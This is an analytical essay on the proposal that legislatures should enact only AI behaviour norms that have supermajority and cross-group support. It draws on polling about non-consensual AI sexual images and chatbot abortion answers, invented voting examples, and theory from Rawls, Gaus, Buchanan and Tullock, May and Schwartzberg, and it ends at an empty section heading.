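# Legislating only the AI norms that have broad cross-group support

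## What the proposal says and the voting rules behind it

AI behaviour norms are rules about what an AI system must, may or must not do or say. One proposal is that a legislature should enact only the norms that have the support of both a large majority and each main group in the society, and make no law on the rest. The proposal does not cover developers' duties, such as filing safety reports or securing their computers.

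One such norm is a ban on AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent, which most groups support. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found in April 2026 that 88% of American adults would not allow public AI tools to generate sexually explicit content of real adults without consent, with little difference between Democrats (89%), independents (88%) and Republicans (87%). Support also holds up when people hear the other side. The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 86% of registered voters favoured a ban on distributing pornographic deepfakes made without consent after a briefing with arguments for and against it. In the European Union, a ban on AI systems that make such images has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to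 The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The other norm would govern how a chatbot discusses abortion. Campaigners on both sides of the issue already object to what chatbots say. Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, objected in *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical "Abortion Pill Reversal"* (2025) that AI tools regularly sent women to an anti-abortion hotline, which promotes a treatment that medical bodies consider unproven. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, objected that Meta's chatbot warned users about crisis pregnancy centres, which counsel against abortion, and recommended Planned Parenthood, which provides it. The public is also divided. In a January 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 60% of Americans want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, including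 84% of Democrats and those who lean Democratic but only 36% of Republicans and those who lean Republican. The share was 24% among white evangelical Protestants and 82% among people without a religion. Pew asked about abortion law, not chatbots, so these figures are indirect evidence. Still, it is hard to think of a detailed rule that both camps would accept on what a chatbot should tell a pregnant woman.

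### Three decisions in one rule

The proposal, which may be called the consensus-only rule, combines three separate decisions: a norm needs supermajority support to become law, that support must extend across groups, and the legislature does not legislate on norms that fall short. The rule would let the legislature ban the images but keep it from legislating on the abortion answers.

Someone has to set the level of support a norm needs to become law. It could be 60% or 75%, and it could apply to the whole population, to each group within it, or to both. Someone also has to decide what happens to norms that fall short, because "no law" can describe several quite different arrangements. And someone has to word each norm, define the groups, count the support and declare the result. A question is contested if no answer to it reaches the required support. The unlegislated remainder is all the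 questions of AI behaviour on which the legislature makes no rule, for whatever reason.

People who agree on one of these decisions can disagree on another. Two defenders of the proposal might both want a two-thirds threshold, but if one wants judges to do the sorting and the other wants a citizens' assembly, they could easily end up with different laws.

Sorting takes judgement, as the image ban shows. Both American parties oppose sexual images of real people without consent. If the drafter widens the norm to pornography in general, the parties no longer agree. In 2025, 58% of Democrats but 35% of Republicans thought that pornography should be legal in all or most cases, according to PRRI's *Americans' Views on Pornography*. Narrowing the norm also requires choices. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), sets out the European wording,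 which covers "realistic" intimate material of an "identifiable" person and requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A provider falls under the ban if such material is the intended purpose of its system, or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Each of these qualifications changes what the ban covers, and no pollster asked the public about them.

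### Simple majority, supermajority and cross-group support

A simple majority is more than half of the votes cast. A supermajority is any required share above one half, commonly two-thirds, which means supporters must outnumber opponents by at least two to one. A supermajority rule requires more votes to change the law than to keep it, which gives existing law an advantage that political theorists call status quo bias.

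Both of these rules count people across the whole population, regardless of which groups they belong to. Cross-group support is approval at or above a set level within each main group. The idea has precedents. Australians can amend their constitution only with a majority of voters nationwide and majorities in at least four of the six states. In the nineteenth century, the South Carolina politician John C. Calhoun, with the slaveholding South in mind, developed a theory of government called the concurrent majority, which required the consent of each major interest.

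An example with invented votes shows how the tests come apart. A society has 100 voters, 65 in a larger group and 35 in a smaller one, and everybody votes. The legislature considers three norms:

- The image norm: no AI system may make sexual images of real people without their consent.
- The facts norm: a chatbot that a user asks about abortion must keep to medical facts and leave out moral argument.
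- The clinic norm: a chatbot that a user asks about abortion must give the address of the nearest clinic that performs it.

If cross-group support requires 60% of each group, a norm needs 39 votes in the larger group and 21 in the smaller.

| Norm | Larger group (of 65) | Smaller group (of 35) | All (of 100) | Simple majority? | Two-thirds of all? | 60% of each group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
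| Image norm | 60 | 31 | 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facts norm | 58 | 10 | 68 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clinic norm | 50 | 6 | 56 | Yes | No | No |

Under simple majority rule, all three norms become law. Under a two-thirds rule, the clinic norm fails and the facts norm passes, although 25 of the 35 members of the smaller group voted against it. Under the consensus-only rule, only the image norm passes.

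The facts norm's overall support depends heavily on the larger group, which makes up 65% of the population. If *a* is the share of the larger group in favour and *b* the share of the smaller, overall support is 0.65*a* + 0.35*b*. In a population of 100, a unanimous larger group supplies 65 votes, so two votes from the smaller group carry the norm past two-thirds. If the larger group had 67 members, it would need no votes from the smaller one. A supermajority rule therefore protects a minority only to the extent that the minority is big enough or the majority divided enough, a weakness that a test within each group does not have.

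The threshold within each group also affects whether the two-thirds test on the whole population is needed. At 60%, a norm can pass in both groups with 39 and 21 votes but still fail the population test with 60 votes in all, so both tests can affect the result. At two-thirds in each group, the population test is redundant, because overall support is a weighted average of support in the two groups and cannot fall below the lower of the two.

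Real opinion data are less tidy. YouGov also asked about "undressed" images of real adults, for example in underwear or bikinis but without nudity. Overall 76% would not allow AI tools to make them. Suppose that the rule requires two-thirds in each group. If the groups are the parties, the norm passes, since 80% of Democrats, 80% of independents and 68% of Republicans support it. If the groups are men and women, it fails, with 87% of women in favour but only 65% of men. Then again, 17% of the men answered that they did not know. Leave out everyone who did not take a side, and support among men rises to about 78%, which passes comfortably. (The margin of error for the full sample is 3.9 points, and it is wider for each sex separately, so a poll of this size cannot really tell 65% from two-thirds in any case.)

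The choice of groups does not always change the result. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), by the Program for Public Consultation, found that 83% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured compulsory labels on publicly distributed deepfakes. When the same respondents were grouped by state, support was 74% in very Republican states and 85% in very Democratic ones. Support was slightly higher on the Republican side by party and lower by state, but both groupings meet a two-thirds requirement.

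### What "not legislated" can mean

Suppose that the clinic norm has failed and the legislature leaves the matter alone. Three different situations could answer to that description.

The simplest possibility is that no statute deals with the question. Each developer may then decide whether its chatbot gives the clinic's address, withholds it or refuses to discuss the subject, and may change that policy at any time. A later legislature may also pass a law on the question.

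A second possibility is that the law protects a freedom. It might guarantee that users can choose how a chatbot handles the subject, which would bind the developer. Or it might forbid officials to punish a developer for its choice, which would bind the state but guarantee users nothing.

The remaining possibility is preemption, in which a higher law forbids lower governments from making their own rule. One example is the proposed federal ban on state AI laws covered in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Under preemption, users have no more say over the chatbot than they would if the law were silent, and their state or province can no longer make a rule to help them.

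Under the words "otherwise do not legislate", the legislature passes no law on contested questions. But protecting a freedom or preempting other rules requires a law. A defender who promises to leave contested questions to "user choice" therefore needs to say whether the law securing that choice must meet the same threshold. If it must, it may fail, and users will have only the choices the developer offers. If not, the consensus-only rule has an exception that its one-sentence version omits.

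### How an AI system comes to have a default

Even where the law sets no rule, an AI system has a default, which is what it does when neither the law nor the user has chosen otherwise. Every chatbot has a default on abortion, because it has to respond somehow to a question about it. It can argue one side, survey both sides or refuse to answer, and each response treats the user differently.

A model's defaults build up in stages. The developer first trains the model to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and the model picks up patterns from that writing, including its slants. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, to make the kind of answer the developer prefers more likely. Many developers write these preferences down. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, which it describes in *Our approach to the Model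 Spec* as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Finally, the developer can add standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

A change at any of these stages can alter the answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on principles gathered from members of the public with one trained on a developer's own principles. The two performed equally well on language and mathematics. But on contentious topics, the model trained on the public's principles tended to recast the matter in positive terms instead of refusing. Instructions can also change a model's answers without new training. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and his coauthors found that users rated a model's political answers as less biased after the researchers prompted it to be neutral.

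Developers make these choices differently, as their products show. In *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, The Decoder reported on a Washington Post test of six models in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. The Decoder doubts that "left" and "right" are adequate labels, since on some topics one of the two positions conflicts with scientific consensus. But labelling alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between two products.

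OpenAI wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025) that "the defaults of a model are powerful", and that on some matters no single default will satisfy everyone. It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers, then compared their rankings with those a model produced by applying the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered in several subjects, including political and sexual content. A legislature under the consensus-only rule would most often have to refrain from setting norms on these two subjects.

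### Majority imposition

The proposal is meant to prevent majority imposition, in which a majority uses the law to make AI systems give its own answer to a question that a substantial group answers differently. Members of that group then receive the majority's answer whenever they use the system. Long before computers, Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill wrote about this worry as the tyranny of the majority. Tocqueville argued that if one man with unlimited power may abuse it, there is no reason to suppose that a majority will not.

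A legislature with a bare majority against abortion could require every chatbot in its territory to give out an anti-abortion hotline, while a neighbouring legislature with a bare majority the other way could require a referral to Planned Parenthood. Both laws would have passed by a proper vote, but defenders of the consensus-only rule think this is not enough. Many of them appeal to public justification, the requirement that the use of political power be acceptable to all reasonable people subject to it.

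One reason to fear this more from a law on AI than from any other law about speech is that AI reaches so many people. YouGov found that 60% of the Americans it asked had used AI to look up the answer to a question, 30% to get health advice and 25% to get advice on a personal matter. A few companies supply most of the systems, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes the concern that this concentration could affect what the public reads. The concentration is also convenient for a government, because a rule that binds a handful of firms changes the answers in millions of private conversations, and the people in those conversations may never notice. Search results at least show several sources side by side, but Fortune (2025) reported in an article on chatbots and elections that AI answers are increasingly replacing them.

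A majority could also use such a law to help it win elections. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested popular chatbots with a questionnaire from the 2022 Danish general election and found that all of them tended to favor certain parties when asked whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). That slant came from the systems' defaults, not a government order, and a slanted answer does not necessarily change a vote. But a governing party with the power to write the answers would have an obvious motive to slant them in its own favor.

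Every law overrides somebody. The image ban would override the 4% of YouGov's respondents who would allow AI tools to make sexual images of real adults without consent. Those people are scattered through the population, and support for the ban was at least 79% in every party, sex, age, race, education, income and regional group for which YouGov published a figure. On abortion, by contrast, a national majority would override a minority that includes most Republicans and about three-quarters of white evangelical Protestants.

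## The case for legislating only what all major groups support

Defenders of the consensus-only rule have to explain why it matters who loses a vote, and not just how many people lose. Their main arguments come from older political theory. The American philosophers John Rawls and Gerald Gaus argued from what free and equal citizens owe one another, while the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued from what a self-interested person would choose. None of the four proposed the rule in this form, so defenders have to adapt their arguments, some of which fit the rule better than others.

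### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls observed that people in free societies who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree about religion, morality and how to live, and he saw no prospect that they would stop. He thought they could nevertheless agree on the principles that govern their shared institutions, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus.

Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applied the idea to AI. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues roughly as follows:

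1. People hold different and reasonable moral beliefs, and evidence and argument will not bring them all to one view. This would be so even if one view were true and its holders knew it.
2. Anyone who builds AI on a single moral doctrine therefore imposes it on people who reject it. With a powerful technology, this can become a form of domination.
3. People can agree on principles for one subject without agreeing on morality as a whole.
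4. The principles for AI should therefore be ones that people with different outlooks can each endorse.

A defender of the consensus-only rule goes further and argues that a legislature should enact an AI behaviour norm only if the norm has this kind of support. On this view, law is the clearest case of imposition because the state punishes those who disobey. Gabriel does not make this argument. He was asking which principles AI should follow, not which statutes a parliament may pass. He also considers other fair ways to choose those principles, such as asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society, or adding up individual views.

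His main example of an overlapping consensus is human rights. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, some because they see a contract between citizen and state, and some because rights have a good record of preventing harm. The ban on sexual images of real people could win support in the same way. A conservative Christian might favour it out of a belief in modesty, a feminist because she sees such images as a weapon against women, and a libertarian because he thinks people own their likeness. They could all support the ban without settling anything else about sexual ethics.

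Rawls supports this position less than he seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, he required this kind of justification only for constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice. Rules on how a chatbot discusses abortion may be neither. Jonathan Quong applies the requirement to laws in general, which is closer to what the defender needs.

People's votes can also differ from what they have reason to support. Most philosophers in this tradition therefore ask what a person would endorse with better information and clearer reasoning. Without this step, which they call idealization, someone's laziness or confusion could defeat a good law. A legislature cannot poll idealized citizens, but it could come closer by presenting the arguments on both sides before asking people's opinions, as the Program for Public Consultation did with pornographic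 deepfakes. That survey's result is better evidence of what idealized citizens would support than the same figure from an ordinary poll.

### Gaus and the comparison with no law

Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, held that respect for people as free and equal requires the state to justify coercive laws to every member of the public. His standard was stricter than Rawls's. He applied it to each law and let people reject a law on religious as well as secular grounds, as Steffen Ganghof (2012) explains in *Does Public Reason Require Supermajoritarian Democracy?*

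Gaus combines this demand for justification with the premise that liberty is the norm and coercion always needs a special reason. It follows that a law is justified only if each reasonable person has reason, by her own standards, to prefer it to having no law on the matter.

Suppose a legislature wants chatbots to make clear that they are machines, and has four drafts. The first requires a chatbot to say so at the start of each conversation, the second whenever a user asks, and the third every ten minutes. The fourth bans chatbots from using a humanlike voice. Ann likes the voice ban best, then disclosure at the start, then on request, then every ten minutes, and she would take any of them over no law. Ben likes disclosure on request best, then at the start, then every ten minutes, but he would rather have no law than the voice ban. The ten-minute draft can be ruled out because both of them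 prefer disclosure at the start, and the voice ban can be ruled out because Ben prefers no law. Ann and Ben disagree about which of the remaining two drafts is better, but each would accept either. Gaus called the options that remain after this kind of elimination the optimal eligible set.

On his earlier account, people vote only after this step, to pick one law from the set. If the set is empty, there should be no law. The clinic norm, which would make chatbots give the address of the nearest abortion clinic, would almost certainly fail, since many opponents of abortion would rather have no rule than that one.

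Matthew Lister (2011), reviewing *The Order of Public Reason*, Gaus's longest book on the subject, describes Gaus's default in the absence of a rule as "blameless liberty", in which a person's conduct is nobody else's business. Gaus added rights that give each individual authority over a sphere of life, such as privacy or private property. These rights give defenders a positive reason to leave contested questions to users, but also a reason to leave the same questions to developers. A user can claim that her conversation about abortion is private, and the company can claim that its model is its property.

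Gaus also favoured making laws hard to pass. A legislature can enact a law that some people have good reason to reject, or fail to enact one that everybody has reason to accept, and he thought the first mistake was worse. Ganghof replies that one can be suspicious of coercion without biasing the legislature against new laws. If people agree on which laws are eligible, each of those laws is better than no law for everyone, so a supermajority requirement protects nobody. If they disagree, he thinks the principle against coercion is too vague to determine the voting rule. Besides, political change is already hard, because reaching agreement takes effort and people tend to prefer familiar arrangements.

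Taken literally, Gaus's test might stop nearly every law, since even the image ban has a few opponents. Gaus could answer that his test concerns people who reason well and legislate impartially, and that many of these opponents would change their minds if they thought about the ban from the position of the person in the picture. Some would still oppose it. Chad Van Schoelandt, in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, considers deeply illiberal people who reject basic protections. Theorists usually deal with them by idealizing their reasoning or by counting only those who hold liberal values. He argues that neither approach fits the original aim of justifying the law to people from their own point of view.

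The consensus-only rule avoids the problem by requiring the support of a share of each group, such as 60%, instead of every person. But it can then override up to 40% of a group's members, which is inconsistent with Gaus's argument. A defender can say that votes are only evidence of who has good reason to object, and that opposition is stronger evidence of this when it is concentrated in one group than when the same number of opponents are spread across all groups. This is plausible, but it makes the rule at best an approximation of Gaus's principle.

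### The cost of bad laws and the cost of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock argued without a premise about respect. They imagined a person who has to choose a voting rule for a class of future decisions without knowing which side of them she will be on. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available on Econlib, explains that she would choose by comparing two kinds of cost.

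External costs are what a citizen expects to lose when other people make decisions against her interests. They are highest if any one person can legislate for everybody, fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero only at unanimity, when she can veto anything that would harm her. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) notes that under any weaker rule, some people may impose costs on others without their consent. Majority rule does this whenever it produces a losing side, and Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, notes that the losers cannot claim compensation.

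Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise with the required share of votes, and steeply near unanimity. When a vote must be unanimous, everyone has a reason to hold out for a better deal, because the others can't turn to somebody else as they could under a lower threshold. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of towns where objections from 20% of nearby property owners can stop a change in permitted land use. Getting 80% to consent is much easier than getting 100%, because a stubborn owner knows that the others may go ahead without him.

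The best threshold is the one at which the two costs add up to the least. Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without numbers, but an invented example shows how the threshold depends on harm. Let *s* be the required share of votes, *h* the external cost a person would expect if anyone could legislate alone, and *c* the difficulty of reaching agreement. Suppose that external costs are *h*(1 − *s*), which falls to zero at unanimity, and that decision costs are *c*/(1 − *s*), which grows without limit as unanimity approaches. The total is lowest at *s* = 1 − √(*c*/*h*), where it equals 2√(*ch*). With *c* set at 1:

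| Expected harm (*h*) | Best threshold | Total cost at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 9 | 67% | 6 |
| 16 | 75% | 8 |
| 100 | 90% | 20 |

The threshold rises with *h* because requiring one more vote then prevents more expected harm, which justifies more bargaining. A threshold of 50% has no special status, and Buchanan and Tullock make the same point about their general version, in which a simple majority is one possible rule among many.

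The right-hand column helps show when a person would choose not to legislate. She must also compare the total with the harm she would expect if there were no collective decision. If she puts that harm at 7, she would accept a two-thirds rule for decisions with an expected harm of 9, since its total of 6 is less than 7. If the expected harm is 16, even the best voting rule gives her a total of 8, so she would prefer no collective decision. Buchanan and Tullock thought that changes to basic human and property rights were often like this, and that a person might reasonably refuse collective decisions about them unless she had something close to a veto.

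Applied to AI behaviour norms, the argument has three premises. People choosing a voting rule do not know whether they will win or lose under it. A law about how AI systems treat deep moral questions can seriously harm the losers. Agreement on such questions is also hard to reach. The conclusion is that legislating these norms should require a high threshold of support, and that some should not be legislated at all.

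This supports the consensus-only rule for some norms but not for all of them. Buchanan and Tullock say that a society should not use the same voting rule for everything. Compulsory labels on deepfakes burden their opponents very little, so on this reasoning a lower threshold would do. The harm from having no law also varies. A woman whose face appears in sexual images she never agreed to suffers a great deal from the lack of a law, and anyone who thinks this could happen to them has a reason to want a lower threshold. Anyone defending one high threshold for every AI behaviour norm would have to argue that sorting norms by expected harm would be too difficult or too easy to abuse.

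Douglas Rae (1975), a political scientist at Yale, criticized the ideal of consent itself. He argued that decision by consensus is logically unattainable because people seem to remain vulnerable to the authority of others under any arrangement. His criticism applies less to the consensus-only rule than to the ideal behind it, because the rule does not require everyone's consent.

### What is different about AI

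A law about AI behaviour can reach every user of a system at once, so a bad one can impose harm on more people. It may also be hard to escape. Buchanan and Tullock observed that people can limit the harm from a bad collective decision by moving to another jurisdiction, but moving helps less if the same product is sold everywhere. Gabriel wrote that advanced AI may prove to be a global technology like the Internet, whose basic design still matters everywhere despite governments' attempts to adapt it locally. If one large jurisdiction's rule shapes the product for everyone, people with no vote there will live under it. How often this happens depends on the developer, which can give a model different instructions in different countries and so may not need to apply the rule elsewhere.

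Values also differ between communities, so a uniform rule will suit some of them badly. Buchanan and Tullock argued that sharply divided communities should decide fewer things collectively, because their members have more to fear from one another's decisions and find agreement harder to reach. They thought many activities that Sweden could sensibly run through the state should stay private in India, Switzerland or the United States. Gabriel is more cautious about leaving matters to each community, because an oppressive practice can have widespread support within a society. He thinks AI may need built-in limits even then. On his view, broad support does not by itself make a norm acceptable. A defender of the consensus-only rule can agree, since the rule only determines which norms a legislature may enact, not which ones it should.

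Defenders can also argue that contested rules would not last. A law that passes with 51% of the votes may not survive the next election. Rival laws on abortion referrals could replace each other, so the same chatbot would answer the same question differently every few years. Rawls wanted institutions to last because citizens have reasons to accept them, not merely because someone can enforce them. The image ban has broad support in both parties, so it should easily survive a change of government. The political theorist Stephen Holmes has explored the related idea that a democracy may protect itself by keeping divisive issues off its agenda. But even without a law, a chatbot's answers may not be stable, because its developer can change them at any time.

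### Proposals for a shared moral floor

In the Boston Globe article *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls for a short list of absolute prohibitions that anybody could remember and that all nations developing AI models would have to agree on. His five examples are that humans keep ultimate authority over AI and that AI must not evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable. An AI system's human supervisor would decide about behaviour that is objectionable only in some cases.

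The division between a few firm prohibitions and a large area of discretion is close to the consensus-only rule, but the examples are much vaguer than a statute could be. Both sides of the abortion debate could accept "do not cause harm", but they would disagree about whether a chatbot causes harm by giving a clinic's address or by withholding it. The supervisor could not settle this until somebody decided whether it fell under the prohibition or under discretion.

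Gabriel found the same weakness in earlier efforts. He cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these principles meant and how to apply them. Private industry wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. Reif's proposal has a similar problem, because countries that use AI but do not develop it would have no part in the agreement.

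Gabriel himself suggests human rights as a floor, but he sees a trade-off here too. Rights against violence and interference have very wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods and services would give developers more guidance but have fewer supporters. He concludes that it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. Such a consensus would need principles that come from a process that includes different cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support after they see them applied.

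A legislature could respond by basing its minimum rules on specific norms instead of general principles. Support for the narrow image ban is better evidence of agreement than support for a principle against harm, because people who favour the ban know roughly what they are supporting.

### Minorities too small to block

All these arguments are meant to protect people who would otherwise lose, but a two-thirds vote can pass a norm that most of a smaller group opposes, as it did with the facts norm. A small enough group, such as a religious minority that makes up 10% of a society, could lose under a two-thirds or 75% rule even if every member opposed the norm.

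The minority of 10% would have a veto only if the threshold were above 90%. The ban on distributing pornographic deepfakes, which has 86% support, would then fail, and so would compulsory labels on deepfakes. Any other tenth of the population could also block a law, even if its members shared nothing but their opposition to it. A defender of the proposal therefore needs a separate test within each group, which requires the legislature to have a list of groups.

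The rule's effect depends heavily on how many groups are listed. It is an ordinary supermajority rule if the only group is the whole population, and close to the unanimity that Gaus's principle implies if every citizen counts as a group. Each added group protects more people but also gives another group the power to hold out. Bargaining was easier in Buchanan and Tullock's towns because one owner's consent could replace another's, but under cross-group support, extra votes from Catholics cannot make up for missing votes among Muslims. Leaders who can deliver their group's votes may demand something unrelated to AI in return.

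One defence is to choose the groups by a general test before anybody knows which norms will come up. The list could consist of groups that keep losing votes on matters important to them, whatever the issue. Even Ganghof, who argues against supermajority rules, limits his case for majority rule to societies without special conditions such as structural minorities. Buchanan and Tullock, however, warn that their analysis has "little relevance" to a society with sharp social, racial or religious divisions in which one coalition starts with a clear advantage, because its members already know that they will usually win. They add that the warning matters less if people can move between groups. In such a divided society, self-interest gives the dominant group no reason to accept a list, so the defender has to return to Rawls's and Gaus's arguments about respect.

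Individual rights could also protect the minority of 10%. If the constitution protects freedom of religion, the minority may not need a veto over AI laws, and nobody has to decide whether it is a major group. But this protects the minority only where a right applies, and a right to worship would not obviously stop a law requiring chatbots to describe the group's beliefs in terms it finds insulting.

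Defenders can also appeal to reasons again and say that a group's size should not matter, since on Gaus's view one reasonable objection is enough to block a law. Someone then has to judge which objections are reasonable, and the political theorist Andrew Lister (2011) argues that reasonable people will disagree even about which laws are eligible.

Any workable list of groups will leave some out. A law hostile to an omitted group would be at least as hard to pass as under simple majority rule, because it would still need a supermajority and the support of every listed group. But any listed group could block a law that the omitted group wants, such as one to stop chatbots from impersonating its clergy.

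## The case for ordinary majority rule

Most legislatures pass ordinary laws by simple majority, and some political theorists see no good reason to treat contested questions differently. Applied to AI, their view would let a simple majority settle even the clinic norm. They accept that majorities make mistakes, but they object that a higher threshold gives some citizens' votes more effect than others', usually the votes of people who prefer things as they are.

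### May's theorem

In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory*, gives them in mathematical form. In plain words they are:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes, and a tie counts as a result.
- Anonymity: the result depends on how many people vote for each option, whoever they are.
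- Neutrality: the rule treats the options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option, the result never moves away from it, and if the vote was a tie, that option now wins.

To see the core of the proof, suppose 100 people split 50 to 50. If they all switch sides, the count is still 50 to 50, so anonymity requires the same result as before and neutrality requires the opposite one. Only a tie satisfies both. Positive responsiveness means that one voter changing sides breaks the tie and that further votes for the winner leave it the winner, so the option with more votes always wins.

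A two-thirds rule breaks neutrality, the requirement that a voting rule treat both options alike. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters want to ban chatbots from posing as a user's romantic partner, and 40 do not. The ban fails because it needs 67 votes. If everybody switches sides, it fails again, with 40 votes. In the first vote, the 40 opponents prevail over the 60 supporters, even though "no ban" is much further from two-thirds support than the ban is. They prevail because 34 votes are enough to block the ban.

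The law then depends on history. Suppose two countries have the same 60 to 40 split in favour of the ban, but one passed it years ago, when it was more popular, and the other never did. Both keep what they have. If opinion in the first country reverses to 60 to 40 against the ban, the majority still cannot repeal it, as long as repeal also takes two-thirds.

The consensus-only rule also violates anonymity. In the society with 65 voters in the larger group and 35 in the smaller, the rule might require support from two-thirds of the whole population and 60% of each group. A norm with 46 votes from the larger group and 21 from the smaller passes with 67. If one supporter in the smaller group and one opponent in the larger group swap votes, the total is still 67, but the norm fails because it has only 20 supporters in the smaller group. A defender will say that this is the purpose of a group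 test, but she then has to explain why the effect of a vote should depend on who casts it.

May's theorem covers only choices between two options, such as adopting a norm or not. For three or more options, *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) uses similar conditions to defend plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half. Dasgupta and Maskin derive majority rule from a different set of conditions, including resistance to tactical voting.

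Michael Rappaport, a legal scholar who has defended supermajority rules with John McGinnis, thinks May's theorem proves little. He argues in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* that anyone who breaks neutrality only has to give a reason. People who tend to overeat can sensibly make it harder for themselves to eat, and a legislature can guard against its bad habits in the same way. He and McGinnis give such reasons for spending laws and constitutional provisions. Special interests push disproportionately for public spending, so a higher threshold can offset their influence. Constitutional provisions last a long time, so they need to be better than ordinary laws, and a demanding procedure helps keep out poor ones.

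Neither reason carries over easily to AI behaviour norms. If the special interest is a company that wants fewer rules, a higher threshold helps it. An AI norm is usually a statute that the next legislature can repeal, so by Rappaport's reasoning it needs a supermajority less than a constitutional provision does.

### A threshold for both sides

A supermajority rule can avoid bias toward the status quo by holding it to the same threshold as any alternative. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, call this a symmetrical rule. With a two-thirds threshold, a vote of 60 for a ban and 40 against is a tie because neither side reaches two-thirds. Goodin and List prove that no voting rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike and avoid ties between unequal sides. Simple majority rule lacks the veto, the usual two-thirds rule treats the options unequally, and a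 symmetrical two-thirds rule allows ties.

A defender of the consensus-only rule can use this. If the options are requiring chatbots to give the clinic's address and forbidding them to, the rule sets the same threshold for both. Goodin and List describe a similar policy for a drug with mild effects. The state might endorse the drug only if 90% certain that it works, ban it only if 90% certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise let shops sell it without endorsement.

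But a tie has consequences too. Goodin and List quote Rae, who challenged anyone to postpone a decision on the legality of abortion in a way they could explain to a pregnant woman. A woman who asks a chatbot for the nearest clinic will also get some kind of answer while the legislature is tied. Goodin and List therefore look for ways to break ties, including letting lower levels of government decide. A defender who accepts that solution cannot also support preemption.

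They do not reject the usual, biased kind of supermajority rule either. They think a veto may be right for a cohesive minority with strong and distinctive interests that a majority might disregard, but that anyone who wants to favour one option has to justify doing so.

### Equal respect for judgement

In *Counting the Many*, the political scientist Melissa Schwartzberg traces supermajority rules to an effort to make decisions easier than they were under unanimity. The medieval church hoped that God would lead all the electors of a pope to the same man. When they kept disagreeing, it accepted that some of them could be mistaken and let a large majority decide. On her account, people did not use supermajority rules mainly to restrain majorities until the past two centuries.

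Schwartzberg's moral argument begins with the counting of votes. Many ancient assemblies decided by shouting, so no one could distinguish individual judgements. Counting people one by one treats each person's judgement as worth having. Schwartzberg thinks a democracy should also presume that citizens' judgements have equal merit, including their judgements of their own interests. A supermajority rule gives extra weight to the judgements of whoever defends the status quo. *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a review of her book in The New Republic by the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, explains her term "enumerated minority", which refers to a side that wins such a vote even though everybody can see that it is smaller.

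One of Schwartzberg's cases resembles the consensus-only rule. In 2005, British Columbia voted on a new electoral system proposed by a citizens' assembly. The government required 60% of the provincial vote and a majority in 60% of the districts. The proposal won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but failed because it received only 57.7% of the provincial vote. In the United States, the Equal Rights Amendment fell three states short of the 38 it needed, and by her count it was only seven votes short across three state senates.

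Another of Schwartzberg's cases makes majority rule harder to defend. In November 2008, 52.3% of California's voters amended the state constitution to end same-sex marriage, less than six months after the state's supreme court had recognized a right to it. A two-thirds requirement would have preserved the right. Schwartzberg still warns vulnerable minorities not to rely on such requirements, because they can block the expansion of rights as readily as their loss.

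She allows some exceptions. A jury may need a supermajority to convict, to give innocent people extra protection, and a narrow set of civil and political rights may deserve similar treatment. A defender of the broad-support requirement could try to add AI norms about political or religious speech to that set. That argument might cover a rule on how chatbots discuss abortion, but hardly one on how software screens job applicants.

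Eric Posner argues in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many* that Schwartzberg's position is inconsistent. She would let a majority amend a constitution by voting for the change twice, with time between the votes for deliberation. Posner points out that this also favours the status quo whenever preferences change between the votes. He adds that clubs, companies and charities voluntarily adopt supermajority rules for stability and to stop a temporary majority from taking advantage of the rest. This is evidence that people see value in such rules, but leaving a country is usually much harder than leaving a club.

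### Disagreement as the reason for voting

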